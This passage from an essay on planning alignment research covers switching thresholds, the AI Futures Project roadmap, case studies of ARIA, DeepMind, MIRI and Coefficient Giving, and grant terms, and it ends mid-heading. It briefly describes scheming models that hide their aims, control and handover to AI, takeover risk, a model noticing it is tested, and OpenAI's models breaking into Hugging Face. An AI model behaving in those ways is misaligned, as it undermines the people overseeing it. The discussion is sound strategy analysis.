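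That threshold assumes switching is free. In practice, a team that changes agendas loses months to hiring, learning and unfinished work. Suppose this costs 15 in either direction:

- A team on the long agenda should leave when 100*p* < 40 − 15, which means *p* is below 25 percent.
- A team on the short agenda should move to the long one when 100*p* − 15 > 40, which means *p* is above 55 percent.

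When its estimate is between 25 and 55 percent, a team should stay on its current agenda, because the better agenda's advantage is too small to make up for what the team would lose by switching. Two directors with the same forecast can therefore be right to work on different agendas. The next table shows an invented team that starts on the long agenda and revises its estimate every quarter.

| Quarter | Estimate of *p* | Agenda if the team switches at 40 percent | Agenda if it uses the band |
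|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Long | Long |
| 2 | 35% | Short | Long |
| 3 | 45% | Long | Long |
| 4 | 30% | Short | Long |
| 5 | 45% | Long | Long |
| 6 | 20% | Short | Short |
| 7 | 35% | Short | Short |

The team that uses the single threshold switches five times and spends 75, nearly twice what the short agenda is worth. The team that uses the band switches once, because after leaving at 20 percent it would return only if *p* rose above 55 percent. Small movements in the forecast therefore can't make it switch back and forth.

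The costs of leaving and returning may differ. Leaving may only mean storing the code and writing up the results, at a cost of 5, while returning means rebuilding a team of specialists, at a cost of 25. The director should then leave sooner, below 35 percent, but return only above 65 percent. If keeping one specialist on the long agenda reduced the cost of returning to 10, the director could return above 50 percent. Keeping the specialist has its own cost, but it makes returning easier, which is the kind of option Haasnoot and colleagues preserve when they keep later measures open.

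Suppose a director thinks useful research ends when AI beats top experts at virtually everything. If the director fully accepts Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, the chance of this happening after 2027 is 35 to 65 percent. The chance of reaching December 2030 before it happens must be lower, quite possibly below 25 percent, in which case a team on the long agenda should leave it. A more sceptical director might estimate *p* at 10 percent if the forecast is right and 60 percent if it is wrong. Weighting the two cases equally gives 35 percent, so a team already on the long agenda would stay, but a new team shouldn't start there. The forecast also leaves out a deliberate slowdown, which would add time.

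If AI doubles the speed of research, a four-year agenda may take two. Software and experiments are likely to speed up more than theory, where the hard part may be judging whether an argument is right. Even without that speedup, a team that has already done one year of the work needs only three more. At each review, the director should therefore ask whether the team has time to finish the remaining work, given the help it will have, rather than reuse the original four-year estimate.

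The example also assumes that everyone works on one agenda. Most agendas have diminishing returns, meaning that the first few researchers add more than the next few, because they take the most promising problems. If the value of each agenda grows with the square root of the share of staff on it, and *x* is the share on the long agenda, the total is

100*p*√*x* + 40√(1 − *x*),

which is largest when *x* = *p*² / (*p*² + 0.16).

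| Chance of at least four years | Best share for the long agenda | Expected value of the best split | Value of the better agenda alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 72 | 60 |
| 50% | 61% | 64 | 50 |
| 40% | 50% | 57 | 40 |
| 30% | 36% | 50 | 40 |
| 20% | 20% | 45 | 40 |
| 10% | 6% | 41 | 40 |

A fall in *p* from 40 to 30 percent would now move about one researcher in seven, whereas the single threshold would have moved everyone. A funder can often make this shift with little disruption by awarding new grants and letting old ones expire. The square root is an illustration, but the result holds whenever early effort is worth more than later effort. It fails when an agenda needs a minimum number of people to achieve anything. A group of six researchers may therefore have to choose one agenda and use the band, while a funder with twenty grants can shift shares. The funder should still ignore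 very small changes in *p*, since even a modest reallocation takes up people's time.

### The roadmap published with AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal for handling advanced AI through international agreement. An accompanying alignment roadmap covers Plan C, a less favourable situation in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months.

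The expected course has four phases. The company prepares until AI triples the effective labour in its AI research. It then uses AI to speed up safety work while guarding against scheming, in which a model hides its aims and works against its users. It pauses once its models could run both AI research and safety research if they were trustworthy, and uses most of its lead to make them so. Finally, it hands them the management of further AI development.

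The most useful feature of the roadmap, for a planner in any field, is that it also covers departures from this course.

| If this turns out to be true | The decision that changes |
|---|---|
| The company has an unusually large lead | Pause before reaching the threshold, since there will still be time for safety work later |
| Security is poor and Chinese progress depends mainly on stolen American work | Slow down earlier, because doing so costs little of the lead |
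| The company can control stronger models, and safety research is waiting for their abilities rather than for people to check the work | Continue past the threshold before handing over |
| The company is confident that its methods prevent scheming in stronger models | Probably continue past the threshold if the safety research is unfinished |
| Alignment looks too hard for a handover | Consider other ways out, such as letting rivals overtake while the company works only on safety |

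The roadmap ties its main decisions to capabilities and conditions, much as water planners tie theirs to sea level. When the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in November, the conditions for pausing stayed the same. A developer following the roadmap would have less time to prepare but would not need a new plan.

However, the threshold is hard to observe, which makes it an ambiguous signpost, in the terms of Dewar and colleagues. Someone has to judge whether models could do the work if they were trustworthy, and a company under pressure to continue can always conclude that the models are not quite capable yet. An outside group could help by designing the tests for the threshold before any company reaches it.

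The roadmap states its conditions well, but it describes itself as rough working notes and considers AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it. It expects companies to act much less reasonably than it recommends, building stronger models too quickly and then keeping humans nominally in charge for too long.

### Chasing forecasts and explaining away warnings

A new forecast may contain little new evidence. If five commentators shorten their timelines after reading the same METR estimate, the director has learned about only one estimate. Directors who change course with each new forecast usually mean well, because they are trying to respond to evidence, but their staff learn that no agenda lasts and start choosing projects they can finish before the next announcement. A director can guard against this by recording the new observation behind each forecast and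 revising *p* only in response to that observation.

Explaining away evidence is harder to catch because each excuse may be reasonable. For example, METR's estimate was uncertain and concerned one company, a benchmark may be unrepresentative, and company leaders have products to sell. Someone who accepts each objection separately can keep their own estimate unchanged while the evidence against it accumulates. It helps to count instances for and against an assumption, as Dewar and colleagues suggest. The assumption's owner writes down each surprise and its direction, including those the team decided not to act on.

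The direction of past revisions matters because a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way the next one will go. If progress has been faster than a team expected six times in a row, the team should shorten its timelines now instead of waiting for a seventh surprise. Todd's results suggest that many people were in this position in 2026. Timelines can also lengthen, as the AI Futures Project's did during 2025.

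A team can use the switching band as an excuse to stay with its current agenda. A team that likes its work will tend to exaggerate the switching cost, and if it sets that cost at 40 or more in the example, no forecast could ever move it from the long agenda. Someone outside the team should therefore estimate the cost, preferably from earlier changes of project. The band can also hide a slow decline from 50 percent to 26, since no single quarter's change is enough to trigger a switch. Once a year, the team can ask which agenda it would choose if it were starting today. If it would choose a different one, it should write down the switching cost that justifies staying and check whether it still believes that estimate.

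A team should pay more attention to the error it would be less able to undo. A funder that moves a few grants too early can move later ones back. A developer that dismisses signs of a dangerous model may not be able to correct the mistake. It should therefore accept more false alarms, and its triggers should stop the work before discussion starts.

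## How alignment programmes have changed course

Several alignment groups have revised their strategies since 2024 and explained why, but none of their explanations describes a trigger agreed in advance. The same questions apply to each group: what the plan was, which assumption failed and how anyone noticed, who could act and how quickly, what the group stopped and kept, and what resulted. The fullest record comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research. ARIA has published its original plan, the call for proposals it later cancelled, and its replacement plan.

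### ARIA's plan for guaranteed safety

In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, proposed a way to let AI run systems such as an electricity grid under a mathematical guarantee. Experts, helped by AI, would model the grid mathematically and define which events count as unsafe. An AI system would then search for a proof that a proposed controller keeps the probability of those events below a set limit, and a trusted program would check the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

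The £59 million programme had three parts. The first would build the languages and software for writing models and checking proofs. The second would adapt frontier AI models to do the modelling and proving, and to train controllers simple enough to verify. The third would try the results in industries such as energy or clinical trials.

Dalrymple also had the political aim of convincing the world that AI with such guarantees could make humanity safe from rogue AI within 15 years, while earning more than 5 percent of what unconstrained AI would earn. In his game-theoretic model, rivals who believed this could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers.

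ARIA intended to give the second part's entire £18 million budget to a single organisation. It ruled out for-profit companies and direct hosting by universities because it doubted they could meet its governance and security standards. The host would have to be a British nonprofit, probably a new one. ARIA began looking for possible founders in August 2024 (ARIA, 2024), and in 2025 it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The main round opened to all applicants, including those teams, on June 25, 2025, with a deadline of October 1.

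### Stopping the £18 million round

ARIA never chose a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on November 28, 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He was responding to a trend across four or five models, which is better evidence than one surprising release. Many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon in ordinary commercial models.

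Dalrymple mentioned to ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that the round would probably end with no winner. The chief technology officer asked whether they could stop it immediately. Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible so close to the deadline, but quickly agreed. The chief executive approved it in a single call. If ARIA had kept to its October deadline, this probably happened in September, about two months before the interview appeared.

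The applicants had a lot to lose by then. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required each bid to run to 30–50 pages and answer five technical and nine organisational questions, on subjects from the powers of the board to the protection of secrets. Bidders also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and ideally letters from people willing to join. If eight teams of four had each spent half their time on a bid since June (these figures are invented), they would together have used more than four years of one person's work, and a cancellation in the last week or two would have saved very little of it. Dalrymple doesn't discuss this lost work in the interview. The teams that ARIA had paid to prepare were at least partly covered, but others presumably worked at their own expense.

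Stopping was still better than collecting bids that ARIA expected to reject, but ARIA could have learned something from them. It had asked bidders to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and to predict how much their own work would add over two years after allowing for general progress in AI. The answers would have been directly relevant to the assumption that Dalrymple had stopped believing. But anyone bidding for £18 million had a strong reason to predict that specialists would stay ahead, so the answers might not have changed his mind. ARIA could have made better use of the same question by running the measurements itself in June and deciding then how good commercial models would have to become to make the round pointless.

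AI in general has since progressed about as fast as Dalrymple expected. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. This supports the bet on commercial models, but checking software against an existing program is easier than checking whether a model of a power grid is faithful. Nobody can observe what a dedicated team would have achieved with the money.

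### Rebuilding the programme

| Date | What ARIA did |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Published the original plan |
| June 25, 2025 | Opened the £18 million round |
| Probably September 2025 | Cancelled it |
| November 28, 2025 | Explained the decision in public |
| Early 2026 | Dropped a planned second call for industrial applications; Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser |
| May 2026 | Published the revised plan and opened a call for cybersecurity projects |
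| October 31, 2026 | Reached a cut-off date for further cybersecurity bids |
| End of 2027 | Programme due to finish |

ARIA stopped the old work within days but took eight months to open the new call. It had not announced the winners by November 2026, so teams that start around the end of the year will have about 12 months. A funder can shorten this gap by sketching the replacement before cancelling the old work, though Dalrymple was grateful for the time to develop the new vision carefully.

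The £18 million went to the first part of the programme, the mathematical toolkit, which now has a much wider purpose. ARIA wants "fleets of AI agents" to use it to produce software, hardware designs and scientific models that come with proofs. Existing contracts for the toolkit continued unchanged. ARIA promised on its *Safeguarded AI* page that current application projects would run to their scheduled end, and said it was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

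One of those projects is a study of drug supply chains by HASH, a start-up. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains before deciding where AI might help. The study was one of the more problem-driven projects in the programme. Its natural next step would have been the second call for industrial applications, but that call no longer exists.

The cancellation also left gaps in the plan, because the £18 million organisation was supposed to approve the toolkit's requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in autumn 2027. Ammann now lists maintenance after the programme ends as an open question. Anyone who drops part of a plan should check which other parts depend on it.

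In November 2025, ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Six months later Ammann gave up a central part of it, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, beginning with software that is hard to attack. ARIA had meanwhile given another reason for dropping the industrial call, which was that fast progress had disproved its assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Three assumptions had therefore failed in well under a year, but ARIA described the evidence in any detail only for the first.

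The toolkit was originally meant to control power grids and make an international agreement possible. ARIA kept it after all three failures, but its purpose is now to protect software. Andrews and colleagues would probably be suspicious of a solution kept after its original problem has been replaced. But ARIA may have chosen well at the start, since a tool that is useful in several possible futures is valuable when forecasts are unreliable.

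The argument that ended the £18 million round may also apply to the toolkit. If commercial models will soon write proofs unaided, they may also soon write the software for storing and checking them. Ammann's list of open questions doesn't include this possibility. The best answer in the revised plan is that people still have to decide what a system should be proved to do, and need a way to inspect those decisions when AI agents produce far more than anyone can read. That seems right, but it supports the parts of the toolkit that help people review specifications much better than the rest.

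ARIA's new cybersecurity work partly resembles PDIA in its short cycles and outside feedback. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the first call offers £2.5–3.5 million to each "blue team", which builds software with proofs of its security, and £2–3 million to a "red team" that attacks the results. Blue teams will work in eight-week sprints, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of November 2026, and the outside attacks will give them feedback that is hard to dismiss. But the May call began by asking for the most ambitious security-critical systems that AI-assisted proof can now verify, which puts the method before the problem. A PDIA team would have started by asking the people who run vulnerable systems what keeps going wrong.

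### DeepMind's interpretability team

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, changed course mainly because a favoured method did badly in the team's own tests. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer language models, which means working out in full what their internal computations do. Its main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would match an idea a person could recognise.

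In March 2025 the team reported that linear probes, a much simpler tool, were better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful intent in users' requests. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise one thing from a model's internal activity. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda's December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), drew on similar evidence from Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested, where a simple way of steering the model's internal activity had worked better than complex methods. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes". Wiblin, the interviewer, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field probably dead.

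*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published around the time of the talk, describes the team's current approach. A focused project starts with a proxy task that stands in for a real safety problem and can be measured on today's models. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and design something new only if those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but within a time limit, and they finish by testing their findings on a proxy task.

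Of all these cases, this is the closest to PDIA. The team chooses a problem before a method, tries the approaches that take the least effort first, and finds out quickly if it is wrong. The main difference is that the researchers select their own problems, partly by asking what they are unusually good at, instead of starting from problems others bring to them. The team works inside an AI developer, however, which should make it easier to find out what the engineers there need.

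One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what mechanics or evolution would be used for, and they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. This is a drawback of demanding early feedback. But Newton and Darwin are remembered because they succeeded, so their example is little evidence of how often open-ended research succeeds. It is also a weaker guide for people who think they may have only a few years. The greater danger may be relying on proxy tasks, since success on today's models may not carry over to stronger ones.

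The change happened gradually over most of 2025. One team changed what it works on but still uses its skills and tools. It is too early to know whether the new projects have made any model safer.

### MIRI and Coefficient Giving

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment, and spent most of its history on theory. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy first, communication second and research third. MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time to prevent human extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers and others much more willing to discuss the danger, and Bourgon called this change "a glimmer of hope".

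In late 2020 MIRI announced that its leaders had lost most of their hope in the research programme it began in 2017. It took another three years to settle on a replacement, partly because there was no obvious one until the public mood changed. A plan can fail before a better option appears, so a team that watches only for failure may stop work with nothing to move to.

MIRI has since gone further in the same direction. Its researchers on the theoretical foundations of AI left during 2024, which would make it hard to return to that work. In 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. The book reached a large audience, but governments have not agreed to a halt. An agreement would be easy to recognise, but until there is one, MIRI has few ways to tell whether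 it is making slow progress or none.

Coefficient Giving's strategy changed without a comparable break. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes its first decade in the field. When it started in 2015, there were few obvious things to fund, and its staff did not know, for example, whether tighter regulation would reduce or increase catastrophic risks. It therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and gave grantees a lot of freedom. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2036. This seemed bold at the time, and Berger and Oehlsen say some of their early views now look accurate or even conservative.

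They give four reasons for the later changes: AI advanced quickly, experts came to agree more about the worst risks, experiments began to show models misbehaving, and governments started to treat AI as a source of national power. The funder now sorts its work into three groups. *Visibility* grants help people see what AI can do, *safeguards* grants pay for technical and policy protections, and *capacity* grants support the people and organisations needed for both.

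Berger and Oehlsen describe the funder's approach as iterative, meaning that it tests different theories of change and adapts. Some of what it has done fits that description. It has funded groups that reached opposite conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons, and it gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own views on AI risk. But Berger and Oehlsen don't name a theory of change that the funder tested and rejected, or any line of grants that it ended. The funder seems to have added new work to the old, which is easy to do while a budget is growing. Their account doesn't show whether it has learned what doesn't work or has just found more things to support.

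### The field's plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts written in April on the forum LessWrong, looks back at a plan that many organisations shared. Its author had helped to write an influential post on responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises to hold back a model if tests find dangerous abilities it can't yet manage. In the author's account, the plan of mid-2024 had three steps:

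1. Buy time, mainly by persuading companies to adopt such policies.
2. Build AI good enough to double or triple the productivity of research, and keep it under control with whatever methods worked, even if those methods would fail on stronger systems.
3. Use the AI's labour in the time gained to find lasting technical and political solutions.

The third step got the least effort, and many people hoped to improvise it. The plan also led people to join Anthropic, develop tests of dangerous abilities, and explore ambitious research that AI might later take over.

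*Have we already lost?* finds the first step in the worst condition. Most companies wrote weaker policies than Anthropic's, many of which never mentioned withdrawing a model, and Anthropic later loosened its own. AI progressed about as fast as the more aggressive forecasts, which left less time. None of the ambitious research agendas produced major results. The American government turned against AI safety, and the author estimates that Anthropic came to employ most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Some readers disputed that estimate, and one pointed out that this had been the plan of Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, not of the whole field.

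The second step went better. *Have we already lost?* reports that improvised alignment methods kept working on stronger models than some people had expected, that models were bad at acting covertly, and that their written reasoning remained fairly honest. Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI, so plans that depend on Anthropic having a lead became more plausible. Some of this optimism looked less justified by July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

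Responsible scaling policies were more explicit triggers than anything in the other cases. They proved weak because the company that would lose money when a trigger fired could also rewrite it. A research team that sets its own triggers has the same problem on a smaller scale, even if someone else watches the indicators.

### Who decided, and on what grounds

| | Rules set in advance | Who decided | Time from signal to decision |
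|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Funding in stages, but no published condition for cancelling | The director, after a colleague's question, with the chief executive's approval | A year of surprises, then a few conversations |
| DeepMind's team | Comparison with simpler methods, but no published pass mark | The team's leaders | Most of 2025 |
| MIRI | None published | Its leaders | About three years |
| Coefficient Giving | None published | Its leaders | Gradual change over a decade |

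ARIA's decision depended most on one person's judgement. Honig's findings support giving a director that kind of freedom, because conditions were unpredictable and Dalrymple knew the technology better than the executives did. But he couldn't use that freedom until someone pointed out that he had it. If the chief technology officer had missed that conversation, ARIA would probably have spent October and November reviewing bids it didn't want. Including the option to stop at every stage of a funding round would make the result depend less on luck.

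DeepMind's team depended less on judgement because it had a measurement that could show its preferred method performing poorly. ARIA relied on a forecast of what commercial models would do, and MIRI on a judgement about the prospects of a whole field. Those are harder to check, but ARIA and MIRI were also making larger decisions, for which no such test existed.

None of the four programmes followed PDIA as a procedure or claimed to. They reached any features they shared with it by other routes, so their later success or failure will be poor evidence about the method.

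The cases also can't show how often changing course is a good idea. Groups that are proud of a change have more reason to write about it than groups that regretted changing or held on to a failing plan. The people who made each decision wrote the explanation afterwards, when it was natural to remember the evidence as clearer than it was. The cases aren't independent either, because most of these groups were reacting to the same rapid progress in AI and many of their staff know each other.

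Similar gaps are common in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes that train people for AI safety and found that none had published a comparison group, although all reject most of their applicants and could follow up those who narrowly missed a place. ARIA could make a comparable check at the end of 2027 by collecting the draft predictions of the teams it paid to prepare bids and running the same measurements on the commercial models available then. If the models fall well short of what the teams predicted, the abilities that ARIA expected to get without paying for them will not have arrived in time.

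## Writing grants and keeping records that allow a change of course

ARIA could stop its £18 million round within days partly because it had not yet promised the money to anyone. A team with a signed grant may be unable to change its plan even after learning that the plan is wrong, because its budget pays for particular activities, its contract lists what it must deliver, and its reports have to show that it delivered them.

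### Why adaptive programmes stall

Around 2016, ODI researchers spent about a year helping Britain's aid department, DFID, to make its programmes more adaptive. Wild, Booth and Valters (2017), in *Putting theory into practice*, report that DFID staff usually accepted the case for adapting but doubted that anyone would reward them for trying. Officials who approved programmes still expected to be told with fair certainty what each would deliver. Commercial contractors preferred concrete outputs because their payments depended on delivering them. In competitive tenders, a bidder who promised definite results could beat one who explained honestly how it would find out what worked.

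Wild and colleagues found supporters among the procurement staff who are often blamed for this. These staff mostly lacked a clear signal from their leaders and examples of contracts that had worked. *The road to adaptive management* reports another common complaint, that donors and contractors keep programme staff apart from the people who handle finance and contracts. A programme officer can then agree to a change that nobody has the authority to pay for.

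### How Britain's aid department changed its rules

DFID reviewed its procedures in 2013 after several programmes failed. It then cut its rulebook to a short set of "Smart Rules", gave each programme a named owner with more authority, and stopped requiring detailed annexes to every proposal. The logframe became optional if a programme had another adequate way of tracking results. Ministers still had to approve anything above £5 million, which covered most programmes.

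Some teams kept the logframe and revised it often. SAVI, a Nigerian programme that helped citizens' groups, the media and state parliaments work together, changed its logframe 14 times in its first phase. Wild and colleagues consider such revisions useful but insufficient, because a team can update its targets without testing anything. Their version of the logframe fixes the outcome and makes the learning process the team's deliverable.

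| Level | What the adaptive logframe contains | How the funder checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The country's economy grows and includes more people | National figures on jobs, skills and productive activity |
| Purpose | A few measurable changes agreed in the first months, such as a law that helps road-building firms to grow | The official gazette, for a new law |
| Output | One only: a rigorous procedure for trying out several strategies | Success criteria and a timeline agreed before each trial; prompt adjustments; six-monthly meetings with a critical outsider; yearly independent reviews |
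| Activities | A work plan for each strategy on trial | Indicators in each work plan |

Under this arrangement, the manager of the invented rice project could have moved staff from training farmers to dealing with their debts without missing an output. But a funder can count trained farmers much more easily than it can judge a procedure, and a team could follow an excellent procedure and achieve nothing. The contract therefore still has to specify the outcome. Wild and colleagues knew of very few well-documented programmes that specified only an outcome and a process for learning how to reach it.

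They also discuss several kinds of contract:

- **Relational contracts** set out how the two sides will work together and make decisions, and leave many of the deliverables open. They suit parties who have worked together before.
- **Payment by results** pays for an outcome and lets the supplier choose the method. In practice, many of DFID's contracts still tied part of the payment to activities listed in advance, and some people feared that suppliers accepted only targets they knew they could meet.
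- **A menu of contracts**, a proposal from contract theory, offers suppliers a choice between a safe contract with a modest reward and a riskier one that pays more for success and penalises failure more heavily. Able suppliers should choose the riskier one, which helps the funder to identify them.

The relational contract looks the most suitable for alignment research. Payment by results needs a result that both sides can verify, and a menu could reward overconfidence in a field where nobody knows which methods will work. The Asia Foundation's funders in the Philippines used something close to a relational contract. Their grant agreements named broad objectives but no specific reforms, and a trusted manager reported first on trial and error and only later on results.

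DFID also gave long, flexible grants to charities with particular expertise, but it ended them, partly out of concern that charities used the money too loosely and without a clear link to results. Flexible funding is hard to defend to a sceptical minister without a record of what the flexibility achieved. Wild and colleagues did not evaluate the new rules, so it is unknown whether the rules improved DFID's programmes. DFID had also paid for ODI's work.

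### Three large programmes in the Pacific

*Adaptive Baseline and Strategy* (Lonsdale, Green and Pruden, 2025) shows how a funder can ask for flexibility and then remove it through the budget. It examines the start of three programmes funded by Australia's foreign ministry and run by the contractor DT Global. The ministry had commissioned all three to work adaptively, but none began with good conditions for doing so.

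| Programme | Budget in Australian dollars | Money free to move at the start | Other difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea: citizens' dealings with government | 80 million over four years | Little, after budget cuts and early promises to existing partners | Only one of 12 inherited partners had much ambition to adapt |
| Timor-Leste: economic governance | 67 million until 2030 | Very little, because of work carried over from an earlier programme | Staff were used to giving technical advice and staying out of politics |
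| Samoa: economic governance | 45 million over eight years | Nearly all of it | No work plan, and a new government that was slow to engage |

The Papua New Guinea team negotiated a fund for unexpected opportunities, but it came to only $400,000 a year, or 2 percent of the budget. The Timor-Leste team won three small flexible funds. The Samoa team, by contrast, could spend its money on almost anything and risked agreeing to whatever the government requested, regardless of its likely effect. Lonsdale and colleagues warn that flexible funding without a strategy can produce "flexible chaos". They recommend writing a strategy early, and signing few new contracts in the last year of a programme if a successor will inherit them.

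Each team assessed how adaptive its programme should be by answering 15 questions about how contentious its issue was, how complex its setting was and how much power the people involved had. Out of 30 points, Papua New Guinea scored 24, Samoa 23 and Timor-Leste 20. A score of 21 or more meant that a programme should be "highly adaptive". Timor-Leste's total fell just short, but its published scores for the three topics add up to 21. A one-point error shouldn't change how a team runs its programme, so the categories are best read as a rough guide.

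The idea that adaptiveness is a matter of degree is more useful when applied to the parts of a programme. The Samoan team planned to run a household survey conventionally and to work on decentralisation very flexibly. In Papua New Guinea, about 80 percent of the portfolio was to change only slightly as the team learned, and the rest was to change freely. Oxfam's *Adaptive management in large programmes* quotes DT Global's guide as advising that adaptive management "should not be undertaken lightly" and may suit only one component of a large programme.

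One reason for caution is that adaptive management takes more work. The team needs data more often and spends more time reviewing it, and its managers make more decisions. It also runs many small trials, each of which may need its own contract and payments. Lonsdale and colleagues expect better results to justify this effort, but say that this has not yet been tested.

Lonsdale, Pruden and Green (2025), in *What have we learned from setting up large-scale adaptive management programmes?*, disclose that DT Global funds the research. DT Global's *Tracking Adaptive Management Initiative* (2024) also lists Lonsdale as the company's lead on adaptive management and as technical director of the Papua New Guinea programme. Pruden works for the company too, and Green advises the same programme as a "critical friend". A contractor has an interest in recommending larger teams and more unallocated money.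 But the finding about early commitments is easy to believe, because it concerns the budgets and doesn't depend on the teams' opinions of their own work.

### A record that an outsider can check

Ramalingam, Wild and Buffardi (2019) acknowledge in *Making adaptive rigour work* that large donors can come to see adaptive management as an excuse for "making things up as you go along". They propose "adaptive rigour", which means keeping an open, written record of what a team intended, decided and did. They suggest recording the reason for each decision in the form "we observe x which means y and we will respond by z".

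Few programmes have done this. *Towards evidence-informed adaptive management* (Hernandez, Ramalingam and Wild, 2019) explains that decisions to adapt often "just happen" while a programme is running. Published accounts usually describe the learning process in general terms and leave out the evidence that led to particular decisions. Outsiders then have trouble telling whether a team changed course because it learned something, lost focus or wanted to hide a failure.

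A log entry for the invented nonprofit might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 June 2027 |
| What we believed | Recorded on 1 March: our check will catch at least eight of ten planted flaws in the developer's next model. Confidence: 70 percent |
| What we observed | It caught five of ten. If it still caught 80 percent on average, a result this poor would occur about 3 percent of the time |
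| What we think it means | The method probably works less well on larger models. It is also possible that the engineer planted subtler flaws this time |
| What we decided | Spend one two-week cycle testing the check on flaws of the earlier kind. Pause work on the user interface and move £20,000 from it to the test |
| What we rejected | Dropping the method now, because waiting two weeks costs little |
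| Who decided | The director. One researcher disagreed and wanted to stop at once |
| What happens next | On 28 June, if the check catches fewer than six of ten, we stop improving it and tell the funder |

The team needs to write down and date its belief before the evidence comes in, or it could write both afterwards and make them agree. When events move quickly, the team can fill in the reasons for a decision later, but it still has to record its predictions beforehand.

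An outsider who reads a year of entries should find some results that disappointed the team, and decisions to carry on as well as to change. Drift shows up as changes that aren't based on any observation, or as a goal that gets easier with each revision. An excuse is usually a new explanation, offered after a prediction fails, that nobody goes on to test. The remark about subtler flaws could easily become an excuse, so the entry includes a date for testing it.

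Hernandez and colleagues advise asking for more evidence when a decision is costly, affects many people or is hard to reverse. The amount of evidence needed also depends on how urgent the decision is and how the harm from wrongly acting compares with the harm from wrongly waiting. A two-week test needs only a short entry like this one. Abandoning the method would end several people's projects, so the team should first get a result from a second model and ask a "red team" of outsiders to look for flaws in the reasoning.

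The record has to stay short, or staff will stop keeping it. They may also write less frankly if they know the funder will read all of it, so the team could leave dissenters' names out of the funder's copy. Neither paper shows that logs lead to better decisions. Both come from a programme that DFID and USAID set up to develop and test the idea, and both present it as preliminary.

### Terms for an alignment grant

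Suppose a funder offers the invented nonprofit £3 million over 24 months. The goal is still a release process that catches planted flaws, as set out in the nonprofit's SearchFrame. The funder divides the money into three parts.

| Share | Amount | Use | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | £1.8 million | Pay and office costs for six people, at £150,000 each per year | The funder and the team together, at a review |
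| 30 percent | £900,000 | Computing, contractors and work with developers | The director, who informs the funder afterwards |
| 10 percent | £300,000 | A reserve for opportunities and surprises | The funder, within five working days of a one-page request |

The large fixed share gives the staff some security, and the director can respond to most discoveries by moving money within the 30 percent. Wild and colleagues describe a similar rule in Syria, where the aid group Mercy Corps could notify its funders of a new partner instead of waiting for their approval. A team that trains large models would need a smaller share for pay and a larger one for computing.

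The reserve is five times the share that the Papua New Guinea programme obtained, but waiting five working days for a reply would use up more than half of an opportunity like OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September 2026. The funder could let the director spend the first £50,000 immediately and explain the spending later. It should also let the team return any unspent reserve without losing future funding. Otherwise, the team will spend the remainder in month 23 to protect that funding.

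The agreement would also contain these terms:

- **A fixed goal.** The team can change its methods freely, but a new goal requires a new agreement.
- **Review dates.** In months 6, 12 and 18, the funder reads the log and decides in writing whether to continue, change or stop the grant. Between those dates, only a trigger that both sides have agreed can reopen the question.
- **Standards for each review.** In month 6, the funder asks mainly how well the team has tested its assumptions. By month 18, it asks how close the developer is to the goal.
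- **Exit payments.** If the funder stops the grant early, all six staff receive three months' pay. Any outside group that the nonprofit has funded receives three months of its own grant.

Ramalingam and colleagues would hold a grantee accountable more for how well it has learned than for whether it kept to its plan. This standard suits the early review better than the later ones, where the goal has to count for more.

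The exit payments need no extra money. If the funder stops the grant after a year, £900,000 remains in the budget for pay and office costs. Three months at the full rate for six people costs £225,000, and closing an outside group's contract might cost another £50,000. That leaves £625,000, plus whatever remains in the other two parts. The payments also give staff less reason to hide bad results. Finance staff on both sides should help draft these terms, since they will make the payments.

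### What the reviews cost

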